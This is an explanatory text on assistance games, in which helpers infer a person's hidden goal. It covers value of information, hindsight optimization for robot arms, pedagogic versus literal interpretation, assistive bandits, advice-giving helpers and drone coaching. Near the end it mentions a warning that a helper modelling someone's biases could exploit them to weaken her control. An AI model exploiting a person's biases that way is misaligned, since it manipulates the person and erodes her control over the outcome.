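The following example uses invented numbers. A person wants either a cup or a bowl, and the helper believes with probability 0.7 that she wants the cup. Compared with managing alone, she saves 10 seconds if the helper fetches the right item and loses 20 if it fetches the wrong one, because she has to deal with that item before getting what she wanted. The helper could also clear the way to both items and leave the rest to her, which saves her 4 seconds. Or it could ask which item she wants, which takes 2 seconds of her time, and then fetch it.

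| The helper's choice | She wants the cup | She wants the bowl | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the cup | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Fetch the bowl | −20 | 10 | −11 |
| Clear the way to both | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ask, then fetch | 8 | 8 | 8 |

For the cup, the expected gain is only $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1$. The guess is right more often than not, but a wrong guess loses twice as much as a right one saves. Clearing the way has a higher expected gain, and asking has the highest.

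To see how sure the helper would have to be before guessing, let $p$ be its belief that she wants the cup. Fetching the cup then saves an expected

$$10p - 20(1-p) = 30p - 20$$

seconds. This is more than the 4 seconds from clearing the way when $p$ is above $24/30 = 0.8$. It is more than the 8 seconds from asking when $p$ is above $28/30$, or about 0.93. A helper that always fetched the likelier item would start guessing at 0.5, far too early.

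The **value of information** is how much better the helper expects to do after learning something, before subtracting the time or effort spent learning it. If the helper knew the answer, it could always save her 10 seconds. Without the answer, at a belief of 0.7, it can expect to save her at most 4 seconds, so the value of the answer is 6 seconds.

| Belief in the cup | Best choice without asking | Expected saving | Value of information |
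|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Clear the way | 4 | 6 |
| 0.7 | Clear the way | 4 | 6 |
| 0.9 | Fetch the cup | 7 | 3 |
| 0.95 | Fetch the cup | 8.5 | 1.5 |

The helper should ask only when the answer is worth more time than the interruption takes. If an interruption delays her by 2 seconds, the helper should ask in the first three rows of the table but not in the last. If she is on the phone and an interruption delays her by 7 seconds, asking saves only 3 seconds, so clearing the way becomes the best choice at a belief of 0.7. With a 7-second delay, the helper shouldn't ask at any belief, because the answer is never worth more than 6 seconds.

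Asking helps less when the helper may mishear the answer. Suppose it mishears 15% of the time. If it simply fetches whatever it hears, asking saves an expected 3.5 seconds, less than clearing the way without asking. The helper can instead treat what it hears as evidence. When it hears "cup", the probability it assigns to the cup rises to about 93%, and it fetches the cup. When it hears "bowl", the probability it assigns to the bowl reaches only about 71%, so it clears the way. Asking then saves about 4.5 seconds after subtracting the time the interruption takes, slightly more than not asking.

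A helper may lose less by watching than by doing either. If the person is about to reach for one of the two items, a helper that waits a second will learn which one she wants without interrupting her. Fern and colleagues argue that people pursuing a goal often reveal it quickly, so in many tasks a helper can do well without planning to gather information.

### Why exact solutions are out of reach

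The cup-and-bowl problem has two goals and a single decision, but real tasks have long sequences of decisions, each of which affects what the helper will know at the next one. Fern and Tadepalli proved that choosing the best actions in a hidden-goal problem with a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but no limit on time. Most computer scientists believe no fast method exists for such problems.

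The result holds even if every action has only one possible outcome. For POMDPs in general, that restriction makes the same question NP-complete, which researchers believe is easier. But hidden-goal problems stay hard because the person can still act unpredictably.

The proof in the 2014 paper turns a known hard puzzle into an assistance problem. In the puzzle, two sides take turns setting switches on or off, and the second side must make every condition on a list true whatever the first side does. In the assistance problem, the person sets her switches by tossing a coin, the helper sets the others, and her hidden goal is one condition from the list. The helper can be sure of satisfying her only if it has a strategy that makes every condition true for every possible run of coin tosses. Determining whether such a strategy exists is the same problem as the original puzzle.

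In the proof, the person's actions reveal nothing about her goal until it is too late to use the information. People don't behave like this in everyday life, and Fern and colleagues call these cases pathological. The theorem rules out a fast method that works for every hidden-goal problem, but it doesn't rule out good methods for the problems that people actually have.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and a helper who meet repeatedly and both learn as they go. In each round, the person sees her current preference and acts, the helper sees only her action and responds, and both receive the same reward. With ten possible preferences and five actions per player, even this short exchange allows about 30 billion joint policies.

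The algorithms run efficiently and, in the long run, earn at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held belief about the limits of computation is wrong. The shortfall from this 63% target, averaged over $T$ rounds, shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/T^{1/4}$. If the two players start with a shared code that links sequences of the person's actions to policies for the helper, it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Ignoring constants, the average shortfall after 10,000 rounds is about a tenth without the code and a hundredth with it.

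The guarantee holds only if the person follows her half of the algorithm, which requires recalculating a joint plan from all her past preferences. People are unlikely to do this, so the limit on what is possible is more informative for designers than the guarantee.

### Help that the person can ignore

Fern and colleagues found a much easier case by restricting what the helper can do. For each action the person might take, the helper has one matching action that makes it easier, such as opening the door she is about to use. If the help suits her goal, she accepts it and gains one point. If it doesn't, she carries on as she would have alone and loses nothing.

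Finding the best policy can still be PSPACE-complete in this case if the world is unpredictable, but a simple rule comes close. The helper keeps a list of the goals that fit everything the person has done so far, weighted by their starting probabilities. At each step, it adds up the weights of the goals for which each possible form of help would be acceptable, and offers the help with the largest total.

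Every refusal then removes at least half of the remaining weight. If the offer suited goals with half the weight or more, her refusal rules out all of those goals. If it suited goals with less than half, then so does the action she took instead, because the helper had offered the action with the largest total. So with eight equally likely goals she can refuse at most three times, and with a thousand at most nine.

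Although this rule never looks more than one step ahead, the average number of refusals is no more than the entropy of the goals, a measure of the helper's initial uncertainty. A helper that doesn't know which goals are common can treat them all as equally likely, and the number of refusals still grows only with the logarithm of the number of goals. No method could do much better in every case, because Fern and colleagues also describe a problem in which any helper must expect refusals numbering at least half the entropy.

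This suggests that designers may gain as much from making mistakes easy to ignore as from improving predictions. Suppose the helper puts the cup within the person's reach instead of in her hand, and she can leave it there without losing any time. A wrong guess then loses 0 seconds instead of 20. At a belief of 0.7, guessing saves an expected 7 seconds instead of 1, even though the helper's predictions are no better. The belief needed to justify guessing over asking falls from about 0.93 to 0.8. Guessing now beats clearing the way whenever $p$ is above 0.4, which always holds for the more likely of two items because its probability is at least 0.5.

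In one of the test environments, a person walks through a grid of rooms with closed doors. If the helper opens the wrong door, she is no worse off than she would be without help, and a helper that opened doors at random would save a quarter of her actions. Another test uses shortcuts to computer folders. Wrong shortcuts are nearly as easy to ignore, but Fern and colleagues claim only that they add no physical effort, and the person still has to read them.

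Many robots don't fit this case. A wheelchair that turns the wrong way takes its rider with it, and an arm holding the wrong bite can't fetch the right one until it puts the first one down. Fern and colleagues' own kitchen test doesn't fit either, because the person can't ignore what the helper does. Designers can sometimes move a robot closer to the easy case by delaying the step that is hard to undo, as the smoothie arm does when it waits to grasp the fruit.

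### The hindsight approximation

Javdani and colleagues needed a method for robots whose help the person can't ignore, because her commands and the robot's movements both steer the same arm. The method also had to be fast, since an arm that pauses during computation feels unresponsive.

Let $x$ be the visible situation, $u$ the person's joystick command and $a$ the robot's action. They work with costs, so lower numbers are better. Let $V_g^{\pi}(x)$ be the expected cost of finishing from $x$ under policy $\pi$ if her goal is $g$. An ideal helper with belief $b$ would achieve

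$$V^*(b) = \min_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{g \sim b}\left[V_g^{\pi}(x)\right]$$

where the policy can respond to evidence but can't see $g$. One policy has to serve every goal she might have, and finding the best one is the hard part. The approximation swaps the minimum and the average:

$$V^{HS}(b) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim b}\left[\min_{\pi} V_g^{\pi}(x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim b}\left[V_g(x)\right]$$

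Now each goal gets its own best policy, as if someone were about to tell the helper which goal is the real one. That is why the method has the name "hindsight optimization". The estimate is never higher than the true cost, because knowing the goal can only help. To score an action, the helper adds its immediate cost to the estimated cost of what follows, which gives

$$Q(b, u, a) = \mathbb{E}_g\left[Q_g(x, u, a)\right]$$

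The helper scores the action separately for each goal, then averages the scores, weighting each by the probability it assigns to that goal. Each score $Q_g$ comes from an ordinary MDP with a known goal. Javdani and colleagues simplified the scores by assuming that the robot would finish the job alone from then on. This also makes the scores less dependent on an accurate human model. With a simple cost function, the robot arm could recalculate its movement 50 times a second.

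The main advantage is that the arm can help before the goal is clear. While the fork is far from the plate, moving it forward brings it closer to every bite, so the arm moves forward even if all the bites are equally likely. A system that waits for a confident prediction would do nothing at this stage. But if the fork is exactly halfway between two equally likely bites, moving it towards one takes it away from the other, so the arm leaves the choice to the person.

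The same averaging explains why the helper never asks a question. The helper's belief after hearing the answer will, on average, equal its belief before asking. In the cup-and-bowl example, its belief that the goal is the cup will go to 1 with probability 0.7 and to 0 with probability 0.3, which averages to the original 0.7. The approximate value is also an average weighted by belief, so asking doesn't raise it, and the helper counts only the penalty for asking.

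The helper in the example could also wait for a second, with a penalty of 1. The approximation assumes that the helper will know the goal after any action, so waiting scores $10 - 1 = 9$. The helper therefore waits, since asking scores 8, clearing the way 4 and fetching the cup 1. If the person does nothing in that second, the helper's belief is unchanged and it waits again. This could continue for some time if the person is also waiting for the helper. Fern and colleagues use the same formula in some of their tests, and note that a helper with a very uncertain belief will often prefer to do nothing.

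Their partial remedy is to look a few turns ahead and apply the formula only at the end. In simulations of the grid of rooms, looking three turns ahead raised the share of actions saved from 54% to 62%, but the time to choose each action rose from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. That delay might be acceptable for a door but not for an arm that has to respond 50 times a second.

Javdani and colleagues give a reasonable defence of leaving out actions meant to gather information. A person steering a robot arm continually gives it evidence about her goal, so the assumption that uncertainty will soon disappear is roughly true. To gather information, the arm would move to where her commands for different goals would differ most, which could take the fork somewhere she doesn't want it. They also cite earlier work suggesting that people find it frustrating to be used as a source of answers. The defence is weaker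 when the person can give only occasional commands or stops steering to see what the robot will do.

### Mistaking the robot's movement for the person's

In shared autonomy, the robot partly controls the arm's path. Many methods for predicting a person's goal look only at where a movement began and where it is now, and assume the person produced all of it. Using such a method on an assisted arm creates a feedback loop. The robot estimates that the cup is the likely goal, moves the arm towards it, and then becomes more confident because it treats that movement as evidence of the person's goal.

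The confidence can grow quickly. Suppose the human model gives a movement towards the cup a probability of 0.8 if she wants the cup and 0.2 if she wants the bowl. The helper starts with a belief of 0.7 that she wants the cup, and moves the arm a little way towards it while she does nothing. If the helper counts that movement as hers, its belief rises to about 0.90, and after a second such movement to about 0.97. Its belief is then above 0.93, the point at which guessing becomes better than asking, though she has given it no evidence.

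Javdani and colleagues break the loop by counting only her commands. For a series of commands $u_1, \dots, u_t$ given in situations $x_1, \dots, x_t$, the evidence for a goal is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{t} \pi(u_i \mid x_i, g)$$

The robot's movements still change the situations $x_i$ in which she gives her commands, but they aren't themselves evidence about her goal. If she lets go of the joystick, the arm may keep moving, but the robot's belief stays the same.

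This removes the most direct source of overconfidence, but the helper still relies on the assumptions in its model of the person. Javdani and colleagues assume that the person steers as if the robot weren't helping. But someone who sees the arm heading for the cup she wants may let go, and the helper learns nothing from that. If she wants the bowl instead, she may push much harder than she would if she were steering alone, and the helper will treat the push as an ordinary command.

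## Theory: when the person acts in order to be understood

Javdani and colleagues' robot arm treats every joystick command as if the person were steering alone. A person who knows that the arm is inferring her goal may steer differently. If she wants the marshmallow on the left, she might push further left than she needs to, so that the arm rules out the carrot sooner. The detour can save her more time than it takes. An arm that treats the push as ordinary steering will still raise its estimate of the probability that she wants the marshmallow, but by less than her behaviour justifies.

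### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best way to do a task alone isn't always the best way to do it in front of a helper. In their example, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each while a robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and each staple is worth $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that only she knows. The robot initially treats all values of $\theta$ as equally likely.

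Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that expects her to ignore it would learn from the two staples only that $\theta$ is between 0 and 0.5. It would act on the average of that range, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own items, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

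Over both turns, two staples lead to a total of $92(1-\theta)$ and one of each leads to 51. One of each is therefore better for her when $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. Someone working alone would choose it only if $\theta$ were exactly 0.5.

The same paper includes a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. A person acting as if alone would go straight to the most rewarding area and stay there. Demonstrations designed to inform the robot also passed through other rewarding areas, and the robot learned her preferences better from them. These demonstrations worked best when the robot expected her to be good at the task but not perfect. If it expected perfection, many different preferences would lead to the same path, so she could not show which were hers.

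### Waiting as a message

Even doing nothing can show what a person wants. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a person and a robot cooking together. She wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or a soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes), and she can't tell the robot which. Each can add one ingredient per turn. If she acts as if alone, she may well start with bread, but both recipes use bread, so the robot can't tell which one she wants. In the best joint solution, she adds tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. Waiting wastes a turn, but the robot can infer that she wants a sandwich, because she would have added tomatoes if she had wanted soup.

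Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) earlier simulated a similar kitchen with four recipes in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*. The person and the robot cooked the right meal 97% of the time when she acted informatively and the robot expected her to, compared with 46% when she acted as if alone and the robot expected that. These figures assume a person who usually picks the better action. With a much more erratic person, the rates fell to 29% and 24%.

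An action's meaning depends on the alternatives. In one of Fisac and colleagues' examples, the choice is between soup and salad, and waiting means soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added spinach. They also point out that several conventions can work equally well. If a person has a blue button and a red button, pressing blue could mean "bring the blue object" or "bring the red object", as long as both sides agree. People tend to settle on the obvious pairing, although it isn't mathematically better than the other.

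Malik and colleagues also made these joint solutions much faster to compute. The imaginary coordinator described earlier has to consider every combination of instructions for every goal the person might have. But during planning, the algorithm already has the robot's response to each of the person's actions, so it can calculate her best action for each goal directly and skip the other combinations. With two ingredients and three recipes, this reduced the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11.

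### Four levels of anticipation in a block-building task

Lazarski and Fisac, in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a case where a robot that ignores such messages leaves the person with no way to get what she wants. The person and the robot are building a shape from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The person adds the third block and the robot adds the fourth. The wide shape needs both blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong block loses one. The person wants the wide shape, and the robot assigns probability $b$ to that.

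A **solitary person** acts as if there were no robot. If she wants the wide shape, she puts her block at the side. If she wants the tall shape, the side and the top are equally good, so she picks each half the time.

The **literal helper** assumes that it is working with this solitary person. When it sees a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives the wide shape a new probability of

$$b' = \frac{1 \times b}{1 \times b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

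The belief can't go higher than this, because the calculation already assumes she never makes a mistake. If $b$ is 0.4, it rises to 0.57, and the robot correctly adds a second block at the side. If $b$ is 0.2, it rises only to 0.33. The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. Putting her block on top wouldn't help her, since the robot would then be certain she wants the tall shape and would put its block at the side. If $b$ is below one third, she can't get the wide shape whatever she does.

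Lazarski and Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. It occurs when every best action for the true goal is also a best action for another goal. If the true goal has $k$ best actions and its only rival has $m$, the belief can rise to at most $mb/(mb + k(1-b))$.

The **informative person** anticipates the literal helper. She expects it to usually choose the action it thinks is better, but not always. Suppose $b$ is 0.2 and the helper is about 2.7 times as likely to choose an action that it expects to score one point more. It then answers a side block with another side block 34% of the time, and a top block with another top block 12% of the time. Her expected scores are:

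| Where she puts her block | If she wants the wide shape | If she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape now has a reason to prefer the top, because choosing it makes the robot less likely to spoil the shape, while someone who wants the wide shape still prefers the side. This argument depends on the literal helper making occasional mistakes. If it never made any, it would complete the tall shape after either action, and the person who wants that shape would have no reason to prefer the top.

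Finally, the **pragmatic helper** expects the person to be informative. It takes a block at the side to mean the wide shape and a block on top to mean the tall one. If it assumes that she always picks the better action, one block at the side makes it certain of the wide shape, however unlikely it thought that shape was at first. Lazarski and Fisac call such a robot corrigible, meaning that the person can correct its mistaken belief through her actions.

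More levels are unnecessary if the task meets two conditions. First, none of the informative person's best actions for one goal can also be a best action for another, so each of these actions signals a single goal. Second, the pair must score as much while signalling as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The block task meets both conditions, but the paperclip task meets neither. People with slightly different preferences make the same items, and making one of each can be slightly worse for the person.

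Lazarski and Fisac's algorithm, Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response, checks these conditions for a given situation and belief. It works out how the literal helper would respond to each action the person might take, then finds the informative person's best actions for each goal. If two goals share an action, or if signaling reduces the reward, it reports that the method doesn't apply. Otherwise it returns a list matching actions to goals, in which the robot looks up the action it sees. The computing time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions available to each player. This is far less time than planning over every possible belief would take.

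The paper's experiments are calculations of the two helpers' beliefs in the block task for a range of starting beliefs, with no human participants. The literal helper's belief levels off at the ceiling, while the pragmatic helper's approaches certainty as it assumes a more reliable person. That assumption has to be quite strong. By Lazarski and Fisac's formulas, with $b$ at 0.2, a side block raises the pragmatic helper's belief to just 31% if the helper assumes that the person is only 2.7 times as likely to choose an action that is one point better, and the helper still builds the wrong shape. If it assumes that the person is about 150 times as likely, its belief reaches 71%.

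### The case for taking actions literally

A pragmatic helper can also infer a message the person didn't intend. Suppose someone wants the tall shape but isn't thinking about the helper, and puts her block at the side because that spot is as good as any other. The helper concludes that she wants the wide shape and builds that.

To see how much this matters, suppose that 20% of people want the wide shape and that the robot's starting belief matches. The pair then builds the right shape this often:

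| | Person acts as if alone | Person acts to be understood |
|---|---|---|
| Literal helper | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic helper | 60% | 100% |

The literal helper always ends up with the tall shape, which 80% of people want. The pragmatic helper satisfies everyone who signals. Among people who act as if they were alone, it satisfies the 20% who want the wide shape and half of the 80% who want the tall one.

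Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that in any game where both players share a payoff, a literal helper with an informative person does at least as well as a pragmatic helper with a person who acts as if alone. In both pairs, the helper makes a mistaken assumption about the person.

The proof compares each pairing of person and helper with the case where a literal helper works with a person who acts as if she were alone. If she starts trying to be understood, the result can't get worse, because an informative person is defined as one who does at least as well with the literal helper as she would by acting as if alone. If the helper becomes pragmatic while she still acts as if alone, the result can't get better, because the literal helper was already the best response to her.

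Milli and Dragan then used data that Ho and colleagues had collected in 2016 from 60 people recruited online. Each person moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or took away 2 points per step, so there were eight possible sets of rules. Some participants were paid only for their own points. The others were told that a learner would watch their route and that they would also be paid for the learner's points. These teachers often visited several safe colours, or looped over safe tiles, to show the learner that these were safe.

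Milli and Dragan gave the routes to both kinds of helper and checked how often each identified the right rules. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic helper with ordinary routes did worse than the literal helper with teaching routes. But even with teaching routes, the pragmatic helper did slightly worse than the literal helper, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The pragmatic helper did better in simulations where people taught exactly as the model predicted.

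Part of the explanation is that people taught in different ways. The model of teaching fit only 70% of the teachers better, and the other 30% looked more like people acting alone. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pragmatic helper's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal helper's hardly changed. The pragmatic helper would still have been ahead, so Milli and Dragan conclude that the teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways.

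Giving the pragmatic helper a model that predicted the teachers' behaviour better didn't improve the helper's accuracy. Milli and Dragan show that such a model can even make a helper's guesses worse. For example, a model might be very good at predicting actions that have only one meaning, but slightly wrong about an action that could mean two things. It would be accurate overall, but the helper needs it most for the ambiguous action.

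Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic helper responds more to what the person does, even if its model of her is inaccurate, and so gives her more control over the result. In the block task, this is a strong argument when the robot starts out confident and wrong. A person who wants the tall shape but puts her block at the side will get the wrong shape from the pragmatic helper, but she can get the right one next time by putting the block on top. The literal helper won't build the wide shape whatever she does. Its 80% also depends on its starting belief being right about people in general, and doesn't help someone who wants the wide shape every day.

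The reply doesn't show that the pragmatic helper does better on average. In the block task, with a starting belief $b$ below one third that matches how many people want the wide shape, it comes out ahead only if the share of people who signal is greater than

$$\frac{1-3b}{1-b}$$

This is half of people when $b$ is 0.2, and 98% when $b$ is 0.01. When $b$ is 0.4, the two helpers do the same thing after either action, so the dispute makes no practical difference. The reply also relies on the person learning how the robot interprets her actions. That seems reasonable for someone who uses the same feeding arm at every meal, but less so for a visitor who uses a robot once.

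In Malik and colleagues' simulations with four recipes, a robot that expected informative behaviour cooked the right meal more than 90% of the time when the simulated person behaved that way. This fell to about 70% when she acted as if alone, and to about 40% when she also made mistakes. There is little evidence about what real people do. Malik and colleagues' pilot study, which they call very preliminary, found some signs that people do act informatively with a robot. The teachers in Ho and colleagues' work believed they were teaching another person, so the data can't settle how people treat robots.

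A helper might avoid the dispute by working out which kind of person it is helping, but this can also be difficult. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested three language models on incomplete instructions from two speakers, one who relied on context to fill the gaps and one who spoke literally. The models kept using context to interpret the literal speaker in 70% to 92% of cases, even when feedback suggested that this was probably a mistake. In a related experiment, some people also kept to the contextual reading but became less confident, while others started to vary their interpretations.

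### Learning a convention over repeated rounds

A person and a helper who often work together may be able to develop a convention instead of assuming one. In the repeated game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, the helper learns after each round how much reward the two of them earned, but not what any other response would have earned. The person can work that out because she knows her preference.

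Their measure of success, **assistance regret**, compares the two players with the best fixed pair of policies they could have followed. If that pair would have earned a total of $B$ over $T$ rounds, and the players earned $E$, their regret is

$$\alpha B - E$$

The number $\alpha$ is the fraction of the best result that the players aim for. The guarantee described earlier uses $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, or about 63%. If the best pair would have earned 900 points over 1,000 rounds, the target is about 569 points, and players who earned 500 have a regret of about 69.

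Reaching this target doesn't guarantee that the helper is useful. If the person could have earned 600 points alone, she is worse off in a pair that earns 569. Assistance regret measures how well the two learn to coordinate, not whether she needed a helper.

The 63% limit comes from having more preferences than signals. For example, a person might want any of hundreds of dishes but have only 20 buttons, each of which can bring one tray from a long list. Choosing the 20 trays that cover the most dishes is a hard problem called maximum coverage. Efficient methods can guarantee about 63% of the best possible coverage, and researchers believe that none can guarantee more.

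While the person follows her half of the joint plan, the helper tracks, separately for each of her actions, which responses have worked recently. Whenever her plan changes, the helper must find new responses by trial and error, so Ananthakrishnan and colleagues designed her algorithm to change plans rarely. Total regret then grows at most roughly in proportion to $T^{3/4}$.

Shared randomness removes most of this trial and error. Before the first round, the two players draw a random sequence of the person's actions to use as an alarm. When her plan changes, she performs the sequence and then spells out the helper's new policy in an agreed code. If each player has five actions and the game lasts 10,000 rounds, the alarm takes 12 rounds and the policy takes five more. Because the sequence is random, the chance that she performs it by accident is less than 1 in 10,000. The limit on total regret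 falls to roughly $\sqrt{T}$, and no algorithm can improve on that rate by much. But during those 17 rounds, she chooses her actions only to send the message, so they may not help her get what she wants at the time.

These results allow her preferences to change from round to round, but not in response to what the players do. If an opponent could choose each preference after studying the players' strategies, no learning method could close the gap between their performance and that of the best fixed pair of strategies. With three preferences and two signals, the players could fall short by a sixth of a point per round, however long they played. A real person's preferences may well depend on what her helper did earlier, even though she isn't trying to defeat it.

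## Theory: when there is no single fixed goal to infer

The models so far assume that one person has one set of preferences and knows what they are. But someone who has just started using a feeding arm may not yet know which foods she can eat comfortably from it, so her early choices are partly experiments. A helper that treats every choice as evidence of a settled preference can get her preferences wrong.

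### People who are still learning what they want

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this situation as a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem named after slot machines. Each machine, or "arm", pays out at its own unknown average rate. A player has to balance trying new arms against pulling the best one found so far.

In the assistive version, the person suggests an arm, and the helper pulls that arm or another. She then sees which arm it pulled and receives the reward. The helper never sees the reward, so its only evidence is her suggestions, which she makes while she is still learning. The pair's regret is the total reward they lose by not always pulling the best arm.

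If the person already knows what she likes and only occasionally makes mistakes, the helper can simply pull the arm she has suggested most often. The expected regret then stays below a fixed limit however long they continue.

The same rule can fail when a person is still learning what she likes. Suppose she knows that she enjoys soup half the time. She would enjoy a new curry 80% of the time, but if the first one disappoints her, she judges the curry worthless and asks for soup from then on. A helper that serves whatever she has requested most often, following her latest request in a tie, will then serve only soup. On average, she enjoys three fewer meals in every ten than she would with curry, and the helper cannot detect the mistake from her requests.

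Chan and colleagues prove that a helper can avoid this trap if the person most often suggests the option with the best average so far. The helper has to serve every option now and then, whatever she asks for, but less and less often over time. For example, it could serve curry at every meal whose number is a perfect square. She will have eaten 10 of these curries after 100 meals and 100 of them after 10,000 meals. By then she knows that she likes curry, and the unrequested curries make up only 1% of her meals.

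In a variant where the helper either chose an arm itself or let the person choose, helpers trained on simulated people who were still learning their preferences developed a similar pattern. They first tried out options on the person's behalf, then watched what she chose, and then kept choosing her apparent favourite. Helpers trained on a person who already knew her preferences skipped the first step.

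A person who learns badly alone can still be easy to help. For example, someone might stay with an option after a good result and switch after a bad one. Alone, she would abandon even the best option whenever it gave a bad result. But a helper can tell from her next suggestion whether the last result was good or bad, and can then apply the best known learning strategy for her. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, this pair had an average regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner.

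This is the same effect as in the paperclip example, where less efficient work told the robot more. Chan and colleagues also calculate how much information the helper needs. If there are $N$ options and the helper picks a wrong one with probability at most $f$, the person's actions must carry at least

$$(1-f)\log_2 N - 1$$

bits of information about which option is best. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. With 16 options and a 10% error rate, the minimum is 2.6 bits.

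The simulations also include a helper that wrongly assumes the person knows her preferences. The figures below are changes in total reward over 50 rounds, compared with no help.

| How the person learns | Helper has the right model | Helper assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the option with the best average so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a good result, switches after a bad one | +3.75 | −1.97 |
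| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out very good | +2.43 | +1.28 |

In three of the four cases, the wrong assumption made the help worse than no help. A wrong model of *how* she learns can also do harm. A helper trained for the first kind of learner improved results for all four kinds, but a helper trained for a nearly ideal learner worsened results for three of them.

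The most useful result is a negative one, that a helper can stop someone from discovering what she likes by taking her early choices too seriously. The positive results are harder to use because the setting has no lasting consequences from one round to the next, and every simulated person follows a short rule written by the researchers. The helpers learned by trial and error against those rules, which gives an engineer little guidance for modeling how a real person learns.

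### Advice instead of takeover

People may also know what they want but choose badly, for instance by sticking to a first plan. A helper that works out the goal and takes over might mistake a bad habit for a preference. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022), the helper recommends actions and leaves the person to carry them out.

Their helper keeps a belief about her goal and another about her biases, and updates both when it sees how she responds to advice. In their model, she first thinks of an action $a$ herself, then considers the recommended action $a'$. She switches with probability

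$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,[Q(a') - Q(a)]}}$$

where $Q$ is her own estimate of how well each action would turn out and $\beta$ is how reliably she picks the better one. With $\beta = 1$, she takes advice that looks two points better than her own idea 88% of the time, and advice that looks two points worse 12% of the time. Her biases affect $Q$, so she may reject good advice because she misjudges it.

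One simulated task was to plan a day trip from 100 possible sights. About half of the simulated people refused to consider any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. If such a person leaves out a distant museum, she may dislike museums or just be reluctant to change the route. Suggesting a museum close to the route would help tell these two explanations apart.

Across 75 simulated trips, people who made at least 18 decisions with a helper's advice had better plans than people whose helper learned their goal and then took over. A helper that could both advise and change the plan itself was ahead after 8 decisions. When it expected the person to refuse a suggestion to visit a distant sight, it could add the sight directly.

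The other task is managing stock for a business that sells three products. The simulated managers were too optimistic or too pessimistic about demand. Over 50 time steps, they scored 123.7 on average without help and 185.5 with advice. The best system that watched first and then took over scored 165.6. A system that took over knowing the true goal scored 187.6, so advice recovered nearly all of the possible gain. The version that could also act directly scored 175.0, less than advice alone, but over much of the range of effort it scored higher than advice alone for the same effort by the manager.

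De Peuter and Kaski think advice did well mainly because people can ignore it, since the advising helper was only slightly better at inferring goals. A bad recommendation usually changes nothing, but a bad direct action has to be undone. A helper gains the same advantage by putting a cup within someone's reach instead of in their hand.

The simulated people made decisions using the same kind of model the helper used to predict them, which favours the helper. Real people may also accept bad advice, especially if it fits their biases. De Peuter and Kaski warn that a helper with an accurate model of someone's biases could exploit those biases to weaken their control.

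### Coaching someone who wants to manage alone

Some people want to learn to do a task rather than have it done for them. In *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) model this as a "coaching game" and apply it to flying a racing drone. The learner's reward is how well the drone flies now, with help. The coach's reward is how well the learner would fly if the help stopped, which they call the **value of independence**.

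Suppose a beginner takes 60 seconds to fly a lap alone. With full help she takes 30 seconds, but learns nothing. With less help she takes 70 seconds and hits a gate, but afterwards she can fly the lap alone in 50. A helper that maximises her present performance will choose full help, whereas a coach will choose less so that she learns to fly better alone.

The coach controls how much it helps by mixing its command with hers:

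$$a = \lambda a^* + (1-\lambda)a^L$$

Here $a^L$ is the learner's command, $a^*$ is what an expert program would do, and $\lambda$ runs from 0 (no help) to 1 (full control). With $\lambda$ at 0.7, if the expert would turn the drone at 10 degrees per second and the learner doesn't turn it at all, the drone turns at 7 degrees per second. The coach can choose a different $\lambda$ for each direction of movement and change it from moment to moment, for example near a gate.

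Wang and colleagues trained the coach on simulated learners whose skill goes up or down with some probability after each success or failure. They assumed that beginners gain most from successes and that skilled learners gain more from their mistakes, so the coach's strategy depends partly on these assumptions. In a study with 33 people, the coached group's lap times improved more on average than those of two comparison groups, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

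The coach and the learner have different rewards, so this isn't an assistance game. Like the teaching robots described earlier, though, the coach is still an assistant if the person has asked to learn. The two rewards reflect that she may want more help in the middle of a difficult lap than she wanted when she signed up. A coach that holds back then puts her earlier wish ahead of her present one. The model assumes that this is right, which is reasonable for a hobby but less so for someone who is hungry and doesn't want to practice with a fork any more that day.

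### Several people with different goals

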